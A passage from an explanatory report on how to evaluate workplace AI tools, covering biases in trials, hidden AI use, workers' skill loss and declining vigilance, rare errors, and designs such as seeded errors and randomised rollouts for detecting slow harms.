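*The true saving is 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 5% = 27%.*

METR (2026) reports that 30 to 50 percent of developers withheld some tasks from its study. This probably biased the results less than withholding 30 to 50 percent of all tasks would have. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, though the study may have lost the most active AI users.

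Trials can also understate errors when developers withhold the tasks they most want to delegate to AI. Suppose these make up 40 percent of all tasks, and mistakes get through on 4 percent of them and 1 percent of the rest. The trial would measure an error rate of 1 percent, while the true rate would be 0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 1% = 2.2%. The missing tasks would then make AI look both less useful and safer than it is, so an employer that treats the trial's time saving as a cautious estimate should not assume the same of its error rate.

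Even when people submit all their usual tasks, AI may change which tasks they choose to do. Some developers told METR that with agents they attempted different kinds of work that suited AI's strengths. A trial that leaves out such work understates AI's benefit if the work is valuable, and misses the wasted effort if nobody needed it.

Participants can also influence a randomised comparison after tasks are assigned. In the first trial, developers received their assignments in batches and chose what order to do them in. Becker and colleagues note that anyone who did the AI-free tasks while fresh and the others when tired would have made work with AI look slower. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

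### Non-use and contamination

A trial can have a random sample of people and tasks and still compare two groups that both use AI. In an invented example, a job takes 100 minutes without AI, and AI saves 25 minutes for anyone who uses it. In the group offered the tool, 80 percent use it, while 40 percent of the comparison group use AI anyway.

*Average saving with the offer: 0.80 × 25 = 20 minutes.*

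*Average saving in the comparison group: 0.40 × 25 = 10 minutes.*

*Measured difference: 10 minutes, or 0.4 of the effect of use.*

This assumes that AI saves the same amount of time in both groups, whichever tool people use. It also assumes that being offered AI affects people only by getting them to use it, and that colleagues' use doesn't affect people who don't use it.

The measured harm shrinks in the same proportion. If using AI adds 3 uncaught errors per 100 jobs, the trial will show an increase of 1.2 per 100. Detecting an effect 0.4 times as large with the same reliability takes about six times as many people (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25), so a trial big enough to detect the full harm could easily miss the diluted one.

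An evaluator who knows how many people used AI in each group can reverse the calculation, dividing 10 minutes by 0.4 to get 25. Dillon and colleagues used this method to get from an intention-to-treat effect of 1.3 hours a week on email to 3.6 hours for regular Copilot users. The ratio implies that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. But such an estimate applies only to people who use the tool if offered it and otherwise don't. Enthusiasts who would use an AI tool either way add nothing to the difference between the groups, so the trial doesn't show how well they check its output.

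The gap in use between the two groups can almost disappear once a company gives everyone access. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that 75.6 percent of the developers originally offered GitHub Copilot had tried it by January 2024, compared with 64.0 percent of the original comparison group, who had been free to use it since the previous April. On the assumptions above, comparing the two groups at that point would show only about 12 percent of the effect of using Copilot.

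The reverse calculation also fails if people hide their use. If the evaluator in the invented example believes that 20 percent of the comparison group use AI, but 40 percent do, she will divide by 0.6 and conclude that AI saves 17 minutes instead of 25. University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61 percent had avoided revealing their AI use and 55 percent had passed off AI-generated material as their own.

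Rules against AI do not reliably prevent its use. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66 percent of office professionals surveyed for the software company PagerDuty had used AI tools at work that they thought were not permitted. Janke (2026) at PagerDuty reports that the survey covered 1,250 people at large companies, and that 72 percent believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team managing it. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports a lower figure from a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, up to a third of whom were using AI without oversight from their IT department.

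The surveys measured different things, since a person who once tried a forbidden chatbot would count in PagerDuty's figure but perhaps not in Lenovo's. Both companies sell technology to employers. Neither survey covered the comparison group of a trial, whose members might follow the rules more carefully. Still, if even a third of a comparison group used AI, that would seriously dilute the results. Dillon and colleagues cite research finding that 41 percent of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, a few months after their own experiment began.

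### The case for a pilot with volunteers

If an employer plans to give the tool only to people who ask for it, volunteers are the right people to study. In the first invented example, the correct error rate for that rollout is 1.0 percent, as long as less careful colleagues don't start asking for licences too.

Early adopters may also resemble the people who come after them. In the first developer trial, Becker and colleagues found that people who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. Experience with GitHub Copilot or chatbots made no visible difference either. The trial had only 16 developers, so this evidence is weak. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers and randomly chosen staff were about equally satisfied. But Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and seemed to gain more from it. A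 pilot that relied on early adopters at those companies would probably have overstated the average gain.

A biased pilot can still settle a decision if the evaluator knows the direction of the bias. When enthusiastic volunteers save no time with a tool, less enthusiastic colleagues are unlikely to save much, so the employer has good reason not to buy it for everyone. Likewise, a benefit that appears even though developers kept the tasks best suited to the tool out of the trial is probably real. This reasoning is much harder to apply to overreliance, because enthusiastic users could be better or worse than average at catching errors.

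### What the evaluator counts

Even a pilot with the right people can produce a misleading result if it measures the wrong thing. Here are invented results for a benefits office that uses AI to draft letters telling people how much they will receive:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per letter | 20 | 14 |
| Staff satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Blind rating of the writing (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
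| Letters with the wrong amount, per 100 | 2 | 4 |

The office could truthfully report that staff were faster and happier and wrote better letters. Over 100 letters, they save 10 hours. But suppose the appeals team needs 6 hours to put each wrong letter right. The two extra mistakes then take 12 hours to put right, so the organisation loses 2 hours overall. A pilot that covers only the people writing letters will show a saving of 10 hours. Neither figure includes the claimants' own losses, such as a missed rent payment.

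Recording wrong amounts would reveal the problem only if someone recalculated each amount. A reader who rates only the letter can judge whether it is clear, but not whether the amount is right. The doctors who rated patient records in Kenya had a similar limitation.

Results from programming also vary with the setting and the measure. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of developers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, though the last two were not clearly different from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and well defined, with no old code to understand and no colleagues to wait for. Nine of the studies timed tasks, four counted commits and one counted lines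 of code, so some of the difference between settings may be due to what was measured.

Maier and colleagues found an average effect on learning of 0.14 standard deviations across ten studies, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The results depended on whether students could use AI in the exam, and three of the studies allowed it. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes performance with and without AI.

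### Costs that colleagues bear

Office workers have begun to use the word "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but is unhelpful or wrong. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,004 full-time US desk workers in September 2025. Forty percent believed they had received workslop in the previous month, and on average they estimated that it made up 15.4 percent of the work they received. Managers were more likely to report it (54 percent) than non-managers (38.5 percent).

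These figures reflect what recipients believed, and recipients can't always tell whether AI wrote something. People also sent each other bad reports before AI, so the survey doesn't show how much poor work AI has added. But it suggests that an evaluator should ask the managers who receive the work as well as the people who produce it. The University of Melbourne survey found some drawbacks for users themselves. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, and half said they used it instead of collaborating with colleagues.

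In a randomised trial, extra work that AI creates for colleagues can make the tool look more beneficial. If people with AI send longer, vaguer emails, colleagues in the comparison group might spend an extra ten minutes a day working out what they mean. That would slow the comparison group and make the AI group look faster relative to it. Something like this could have happened in the Copilot experiment, where Dillon and colleagues compared workers within the same firms and did not see what they wrote. Any such effect was probably small, because each firm could buy no more than 300 licences.

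### Sponsors and others with a stake in the result

Companies that sell AI tools ran or paid for several of the trials. In other fields, industry-funded researchers have consistently produced work that suits the industry, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). For example, systematic reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. This can happen without dishonesty, because a company can fund honest researchers whose questions already suit it. But these examples don't show whether sponsorship has changed the results of workplace AI trials.

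*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of AI in software development, advises readers to take vendor funding into account, although it calls GitHub's experiments with its own Copilot methodologically rigorous. In one of these, developers finished a programming task 55.8 percent faster with the tool, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Becker and colleagues, who had no coding tool to sell, found a slowdown. This contrast doesn't establish that sponsorship affected the results, because the two experiments also tested different tools on different kinds of work. GitHub's used a single set task, while Becker and colleagues' used real work on large projects that the developers knew well.

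The two Kenyan studies make a better comparison, because they tested the same tool in the same clinics. OpenAI paid for one and the Gates Foundation for the other. In both, doctors gave higher ratings to records made with the tool than to those made without it, and patients' outcomes did not clearly differ. The studies are not fully independent, since Penda was involved in both, but they give no sign that OpenAI's money changed the findings.

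The choice of outcome may have affected which findings readers notice. In their abstract, Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000, and they report that every clinician surveyed thought it had improved care. The patients' reports appear only in the main text. The later trial's main outcome was treatment failure, so its headline result was the lack of a clear effect on patients.

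Registering a main outcome before a trial starts makes it harder to choose a flattering one later. Cui and colleagues registered their study only afterwards, because the companies had run the experiments for their own purchasing decisions and then shared the data. Readers therefore can't use the registration to check whether the researchers picked a favourable measure, although late registration isn't evidence that they did. Companies may also be less willing to share disappointing results. Maier and colleagues looked for signs of missing studies and found a lopsided pattern in the published results, which can arise when unfavourable small studies stay unpublished. But a standard correction identified no missing studies, and real differences between the studies could produce the same pattern.

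Survey respondents can also have a stake in the result. When the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its Copilot users in February 2025, their licences were due to run out at the end of March. The department asked them how much time Copilot saved them and whether they wanted an extension, and 77 percent were "extremely interested" in one. The department acknowledges that wanting to keep Copilot may have influenced their answers about time.

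## What a short trial misses about skill and vigilance

A trial that recruits the right people and measures the right outcomes can still end too soon, because workers lose skill slowly and take time to get used to accepting a tool's output without checking it. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) present a mathematical model of skill loss in which AI raises a worker's output immediately but lowers her skill over years.

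### A model of gradual skill loss

In the model, a worker's skill, $S$, is the amount she can produce without AI, and $\bar{S}$ is the most she could produce if she always practised. She gives a share $u$ of her work to AI. Her skill then changes at this rate:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\bar{S}(1-u) - \kappa S$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. With $u$ fixed, skill settles at $\bar{S}(1-u)$, so a worker who gives half her work to AI ends up with half her potential skill. Her output, $p$, is:

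$$p = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u$$

The first term is the work she does herself, and the second is what AI contributes. Part of the AI's contribution, $\alpha$, is the same whoever uses the tool, as when AI fills in a standard letter. Another part, $\beta S$, depends on her skill, as when she has to judge which suggestions are good. The constant $\gamma$ reduces the gain as she hands over more work, because people delegate the easiest tasks first.

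Suppose, for example, that $\bar{S}=1$, $\kappa=0.3$ a year, $u=0.5$, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\gamma=1$, and that the worker starts at full skill. Her skill $S$ after $t$ years is $0.5 + 0.5e^{-0.3t}$, and her output is $S + 0.2$. She produces 20 percent more than before on day one and about 16 percent more at three months. Her output falls back to its previous level after about 1.7 years and is about 19 percent below it after five.

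A three-month pilot of this tool would show an average gain of about 18 percent. It would probably miss the loss of skill, even if it tested for one, because the worker's unaided output would have fallen by only 3.6 percent. If workers' unaided scores have a standard deviation of 20 percent, a randomised trial would need about 480 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall. After a year the fall is 13 percent, and about 40 people in each group would be enough.

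The worker in this example uses AI more than is optimal in the model. Someone who discounts future output by 10 percent a year would give AI only 7.5 percent of the work, while someone who cares only about today's output would give it 45 percent. Even at 7.5 percent, output eventually falls to about 1 percent below its starting level, but the choice is still rational in the model because the gains come first. Caosun and Aral add that managers may choose heavier use than workers would. In one of their own examples, a manager who expects to stay three years chooses 26 percent, and a worker planning a ten-year career chooses 14 percent.

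### How much depends on the assumptions

Caosun and Aral chose 0.3 for $\kappa$ as an illustration and did not estimate it from data. It means that skill moves halfway to its new level in 2.3 years. This table keeps everything else in the example the same and changes only the speed:

| Speed of skill change ($\kappa$ per year) | Output at 3 months | At 1 year | At 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no loss) | +20% | +20% | +20% |
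| 0.1 | +19% | +15% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +16% | +7% | −19% |
| 1 | +9% | −12% | −30% |

At three months, the first three rows differ by at most 4 percentage points, and few workplace trials can measure output that precisely. A firm could therefore run a good pilot and still not know whether to expect a permanent gain of 20 percent or an eventual loss.

Skill may not decay this smoothly either. In the model, a worker loses some skill with every task given to AI, and the loss is fastest at the start. A real worker might keep nearly all her skill by doing a few hard cases a month, then lose it quickly if she stopped. Reviewing drafts carefully is also a kind of practice.

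The assumption that using AI always leaves people less skilled than doing the work themselves seems the hardest to defend. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that it rules out tools people learn from. The support agents who stayed faster during outages of their AI tool seem to have learned from it. Riva and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in which some described learning new skills with AI, although nobody tested those skills.

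The outages are weaker evidence about how fast skill might decay. At the rate in the example, giving half the work to AI for nine weeks would lower skill by about 2.5 percent, adding roughly a minute to a 42-minute chat. The outage estimates varied by several minutes from week to week, so they could not have shown a change that small.

The example also keeps the tool the same for five years, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ rises by 0.15 a year. The worker's output with AI then never drops below 12 percent above her starting level, and after five years it is 19 percent above. Her skill has fallen as far as before, so on a day when the tool fails she produces 39 percent less than she used to. If she went back to working without AI, she would need 2.3 years to recover half of the loss.

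A firm might reasonably accept this. If the tool is reliable and failures last an hour, the lost skill does little harm, just as few offices suffer when staff forget how to do long division. It does much more harm if the worker needs the same skill to notice when the tool is wrong. In the model, that would make $\beta$ large, but the output formula has no separate term for a serious error that nobody catches.

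### Skill measured after minutes and after a year

There is little evidence on how quickly skill and vigilance actually change. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

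The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and was not clearly faster at the tasks. The paper gives the gap as 17 percent, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15 percent. Because the trial was small, a rough 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a developer needs to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the comparison group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

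This is a failure to learn a new skill. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the trial gives no reason to think they lost any of what they knew. The trial also differs from ordinary work, where a developer would keep using a new library for weeks and might catch up, or might keep delegating and fall further behind. Four participants who used the assistant only to write code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who used it only to ask about concepts averaged 65 percent, but these groups are tiny and the participants chose how to use the assistant.

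Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to get people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to make sure the main trial did not have the same problem.

Lower effort is a more likely explanation for the results of Liu and colleagues, who took GPT-5 away from people after 10 to 15 minutes. They ran two experiments with fractions and one on reading comprehension, in which they analysed results from 168 people. On the last three reading questions, without AI, people who had used it earlier got 76 percent right and skipped 8 percent. The comparison group got 89 percent right and skipped 1 percent. So about half of the 13-point gap comes from skipped questions, which people did not seriously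 try to answer. Skipping also accounts for about half of the 6-point gap in the larger fractions experiment, although the difference in skipping there could be due to chance.

The other half of each gap consists of wrong answers, which could come from lower ability or from hurrying. Participants in the fractions experiments knew that their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so those who had just watched an AI do the work in seconds had little reason to persist. The comparison group had also just practised on similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so part of their lead may come from this warm-up rather than from a loss in the AI group. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI. Testing everyone again a few days later, with pay for correct answers, would help to separate these explanations, because a loss of skill should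 outlast a temporary drop in effort.

The speed of a decline can help identify its cause. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection without AI fell by about a fifth within roughly three months. In the model, with $\kappa=0.3$, skill would fall by only 7 percent in that time even if AI did all the work. Reduced attention or a change in the patients is therefore a more plausible explanation than lost skill.

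*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ordinary work, but it also has the weakest measurements. The researchers spent a year with cancer specialists at a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. The tool, a specialised planning system rather than a chatbot, proposes how much radiation to deliver and where, and staff review and adjust the plan. The 42 participants included doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out the details of each plan. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched staff work and explain their thinking in 52 sessions.

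In the early months, planning became 15 percent faster and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the tool, they could still do it, but it took them longer than before.

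Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong, because they report no timed test from before the tool arrived and had no comparison group. Months of workshops on what AI does to their expertise may also have made staff quicker to notice, or imagine, a decline. Making fewer candidate plans could be careless or a sensible response to a good first draft. The study does show that experienced staff can come to believe they are losing skill while every figure the hospital collects is improving. A three-month pilot would have ended before most of them reported this.

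### Why people may check less as a tool improves

Checking takes time, so it is worth less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the example of someone reviewing a short financial summary. A complete check takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through loses 10 hours. Checking everything saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5 percent.

Suppose a supplier improves its tool so that 1 percent of summaries contain an error instead of 10 percent. A reviewer who follows this rule would check every summary from the old version and none from the new one. If her checks catch everything, the number of errors that reach the reader rises from 0 to 1 in every 100 summaries. She is still right to stop checking, because every 100 summaries now require 10 hours to correct an error instead of 45 hours of checking. This assumes that the error does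 no harm beyond those 10 hours, which would be false if it led someone to sell the wrong company.

*Counting the Bandages* tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which checked more when the experimenters gave it a higher error rate but did not follow the rule exactly. People seem to make a looser version of the same calculation. Those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left unimportant work unchecked. But such a calculation can't explain why others stopped paying attention without noticing at the time.

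*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, tested whether a better tool makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He knew the right answers because the applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received recommendations from a predictive algorithm, not generative AI, that was right about 85 percent of the time, 75 percent of the time or always, and he told them how accurate theirs was.

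Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent one, and followed its advice more often. They also made slightly worse decisions, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that accounted for recruiters' confidence, not in the share of correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made correct decisions 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker algorithm and 74.4 percent with the better one. He points out that a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better algorithm would have been right 85 percent of the time. On that measure, the recruiters lost accuracy through underreliance, by rejecting good advice, although the title of Dell'Acqua's paper suggests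 overreliance. Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters lowered their performance by following the better algorithm more often, which is hard to reconcile with the 85 percent figure.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also notes that the two descriptions differed in more than the percentage. For example, recruiters read that the better algorithm had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", and this wording could have influenced them. He is more confident in the finding on time and effort, which is the one that matters for vigilance. But the experiment lasted only about an hour, so it measured how people respond to a stated error rate, not how their checking changes after months without a visible mistake.

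In a newer experiment, people saw the errors for themselves. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five wrong depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five.

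People therefore relied on the tool only slightly more when they had seen fewer errors. If they expected the success rate they had seen to hold for the new diagrams, using the tool was worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the last. The first group's low bids look more like underreliance than blind trust, although participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted that they could. Because participants could not correct the tool's diagrams, the experiment measured their willingness to use AI but not whether they would check its output.

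Both experiments, along with the support agents who followed more suggestions each month, make it plausible that people's checking changes as they gain experience with a tool. Neither experiment shows that vigilance declines over a year of use. During a pilot, most users are new to the tool and many know that someone is evaluating it. If they catch 80 percent of its errors then, an employer should not assume that they will still catch as many two years later.

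### Harms too rare for a pilot to contain

Some errors are so rare that a pilot may not include even one. Suppose 500 people use an AI assistant twice a day for 60 working days, making 60,000 uses, and nobody reports a serious error. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the pilot should have produced three on average, and the chance of seeing none would be:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{60{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

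The pilot's clean record is therefore compatible with a serious error rate as high as about 1 in 20,000, by the usual 95 percent standard. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ after $n$ uses with no error. If the employer then gives the assistant to 5,000 people who each use it twice a day for 220 days a year, there could be up to about 110 serious errors a year. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot can't show that.

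This limit holds only if staff would have noticed every serious error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes researchers had planted. If staff in the pilot would notice one serious error in four, the clean record is compatible with a rate of 1 in 5,000, or 440 errors a year after the rollout. People may notice serious errors more often than minor ones, but a wrong tax category or a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed for months.

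The calculation also treats the 60,000 uses as independent samples of the work the tool will do later. If most of them were meeting summaries, they provide little evidence about contracts. A pilot from April to June includes no year-end accounts, however often people use the tool.

### When the supplier changes the model

A trial's error rate applies to the version of the tool that people used. Suppliers often replace the AI model behind a product, sometimes during a trial. If a tool makes errors in 4 percent of drafts for the first six weeks, and in 1 percent for the next six after the model is replaced, the trial's overall error rate will be 2.5 percent, which is wrong for both versions.

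An update also weakens the evidence on rare harms. If it arrives halfway through the 60,000 uses, only 30,000 are with the new version, and the upper limit for that version doubles to 1 in 10,000. If it arrives after the pilot ends, the employer has no direct evidence about the version the whole workforce will use.

More errors can go uncaught with a better model if it makes them in unfamiliar places. Suppose the old version makes an error in 3 percent of drafts, usually a wrong date. Staff have learned to check dates and catch 80 percent of the errors, so 0.6 in every 100 drafts go out wrong. The new version makes an error in only 1 percent of drafts, usually a missing condition. Staff still check the dates and catch only 20 percent of the errors, so 0.8 in every 100 drafts go out wrong. These numbers are invented, but Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reliance depends partly on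 how clearly they can see where a tool fails, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

Caosun and Aral hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed in their model, but say that both change in practice. Better models raise $\alpha$, while $\beta$ can fall even if the supplier changes nothing, because people engage less with the output as they get used to it. To measure these slower changes, an employer has to run a trial through several versions of the tool. By the time a two-year trial has measured any loss of skill, the error rate from its first months may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

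## Evaluation designs that would detect slow harms

An employer that buys an AI tool after a three-month pilot can still find harms that take two years to develop if it keeps measuring after the rollout. The right method depends on the harm, but most require scores collected before the tool arrives.

### Seeded errors in live work

Seeding drafts with errors is the most direct way to measure overreliance. In the council finance office from the earlier example, an analyst outside the team could change a figure in about one in fifty drafts, chosen at random. Once the reviewer had signed or returned the page, she would restore the figure before the report went out.

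Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system added them to 2.9 percent of bags.

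The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate for planted threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But the planted threats were easier to find, since screeners caught a larger share of them than of the real items (79 percent). Catch rates for planted items are therefore useful for comparing groups or tracking change, but they are a poor estimate of how many real errors people catch.

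Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 with about 100 planted threats per screener, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. That is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took between 159 and 324 threats, depending on the period. If an employer plants only ten mistakes per person per year, the results are therefore too unreliable to justify disciplining anyone.

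Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. An office that reuses its planted mistakes could likewise miss a real decline if staff come to recognise them. People are also better at spotting common targets than rare ones. Planting extra threats keeps screeners alert, so catch rates may be higher than they would be otherwise. The airport system did not record false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score.

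The mistakes should vary in how people can find them. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a test with eight defects in an AI system's data analysis, three of which people could detect only by checking a claim against its evidence. Some mistakes should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

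Evaluators should also record whether the reviewer fixed the mistake. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often after correct assessments (17 percent) as after wrong ones (21 percent).

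### Separating caution from discrimination

A fall in the share of errors caught can mean that a reviewer has become worse at telling wrong pages from right ones, or only that she flags fewer pages of any kind. Signal detection theory separates these by using the false alarms as well. Its measure of discrimination is

$$d' = z(\text{share of errors caught}) - z(\text{share of correct pages flagged})$$

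where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For a reviewer who catches 70 percent of seeded errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct pages, $d'$ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.81. A year later she catches only 50 percent, and the meaning of that depends on her false alarms:

| | Errors caught | Correct pages flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
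| A year later, if she flags less | 50% | 3% | 1.88 |
| A year later, if she discriminates less well | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |

With 3 percent false alarms, she can tell right pages from wrong ones as well as before, but wants stronger evidence before she flags a page. That may be reasonable if the tool has improved. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, and describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. Suppose a missed error does as much harm as a false alarm, and flagging a wrong page is worth as much as passing a right one. In a batch with 10 percent errors, she should then flag a page when what she sees is at least 9 times as likely on a wrong page as on a right one. With 1 percent errors, it should be at least 99 times as likely. If missed errors do far more harm than false alarms, she should flag pages on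 much weaker evidence. The form of the advice can also affect the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people using AI built around hypotheses, not recommendations, kept thresholds similar to those of people without AI.

With 10 percent false alarms, her discrimination has fallen, but $d'$ alone doesn't show whether she has lost skill or stopped looking closely, so the evaluator has to test her both with and without the tool. If $d'$ has fallen only with the tool on, she still has the skill and is probably deferring to the tool. If $d'$ has also fallen with the tool off, in a test where she knows some pages are wrong and has a reason to try, lost skill is more likely. Testing only with the tool could miss lost skill, as in the council's checking-tool example, and testing only without it can't detect overreliance, because there is no AI output to accept.

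Gan and Gan add a third test, of the tool alone. In their model, the squared $d'$ values of independent sources of evidence add. If the reviewer alone has a $d'$ of 1.81 and the tool alone has 2.0, together they should reach $\sqrt{1.81^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.70$ and catch 92 percent of errors with a 10 percent false-alarm rate. If they reach only 2.1, they catch 79 percent at the same false-alarm rate, barely more than the 76 percent the tool catches alone. Either the reviewer and the tool notice the same things, or she is deferring to the tool when she shouldn't. Some of the shortfall may also arise because the tool gives only a pass or fail, not a graded score.

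These measures need a lot of cases. With 100 seeded errors and 100 correct pages in each test, the fall of 0.53 from 1.81 to 1.28 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.6, so it could be chance. Evaluators should usually combine the results of a whole team. A perfect score would make $d'$ infinite, so they also need to correct for it. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number seeded, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent.

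### Randomly scheduled sessions without AI

Planned sessions with the tool switched off measure unaided performance on real work. The finance office could pick one half-day a month at random for each person, announce it that morning and keep the jobs already assigned, so that nobody could save the hard ones for later. The evaluator would compare accuracy in these sessions with accuracy before the rollout and track how it changes. Accidental outages at the customer support firm gave a rough version of this test, but only for speed. The doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial stopped using AI altogether, so their results don't show how people who still use it regularly perform on a day without it.

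If the tool saves 30 minutes a day, each person loses 3 hours a year by working twelve half-day sessions without it. Interpreting the results is a bigger problem than the lost time. People may use a chatbot on their own phones, or try harder than usual because they know the session counts. They may also be slow at first only because they have to find their old templates. And each session is practice, which may preserve the skill it measures. An employer can test for this by randomly assigning some people a session every month and others one every six months, then checking whether skills decline more in the second group.

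The number of cases needed depends on the size of the decline. The Polish colonoscopy study found a fall in detection from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of that size by the usual 95 percent standard, each period needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 825 \text{ cases}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.284, $p_2$ is 0.224 and $\bar{p}$ is their average. A fall half as large would take about four times as many.

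Cases from one worker resemble each other, so the evaluator needs more of them. The correction multiplies the number by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of cases per worker and $\rho$ is the correlation between two cases from the same worker. With 40 cases per worker and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.78, so each period needs about 1,470 cases, or 37 workers. The baggage data imply a similar correlation, since a reliability of 0.7 from 100 planted threats corresponds to 0.023. The correction errs toward too many cases when the same workers are in both periods, because lasting differences between them then cancel out.

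### Rolling out the tool in random order

A stepped-wedge rollout adds the comparison group that a before-and-after study lacks. The employer gives the tool to groups in random order, as in this schedule for the council:

| | First half of year 1 | Second half of year 1 | First half of year 2 | Second half of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams drawn first | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Teams drawn second | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
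| Teams drawn third | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

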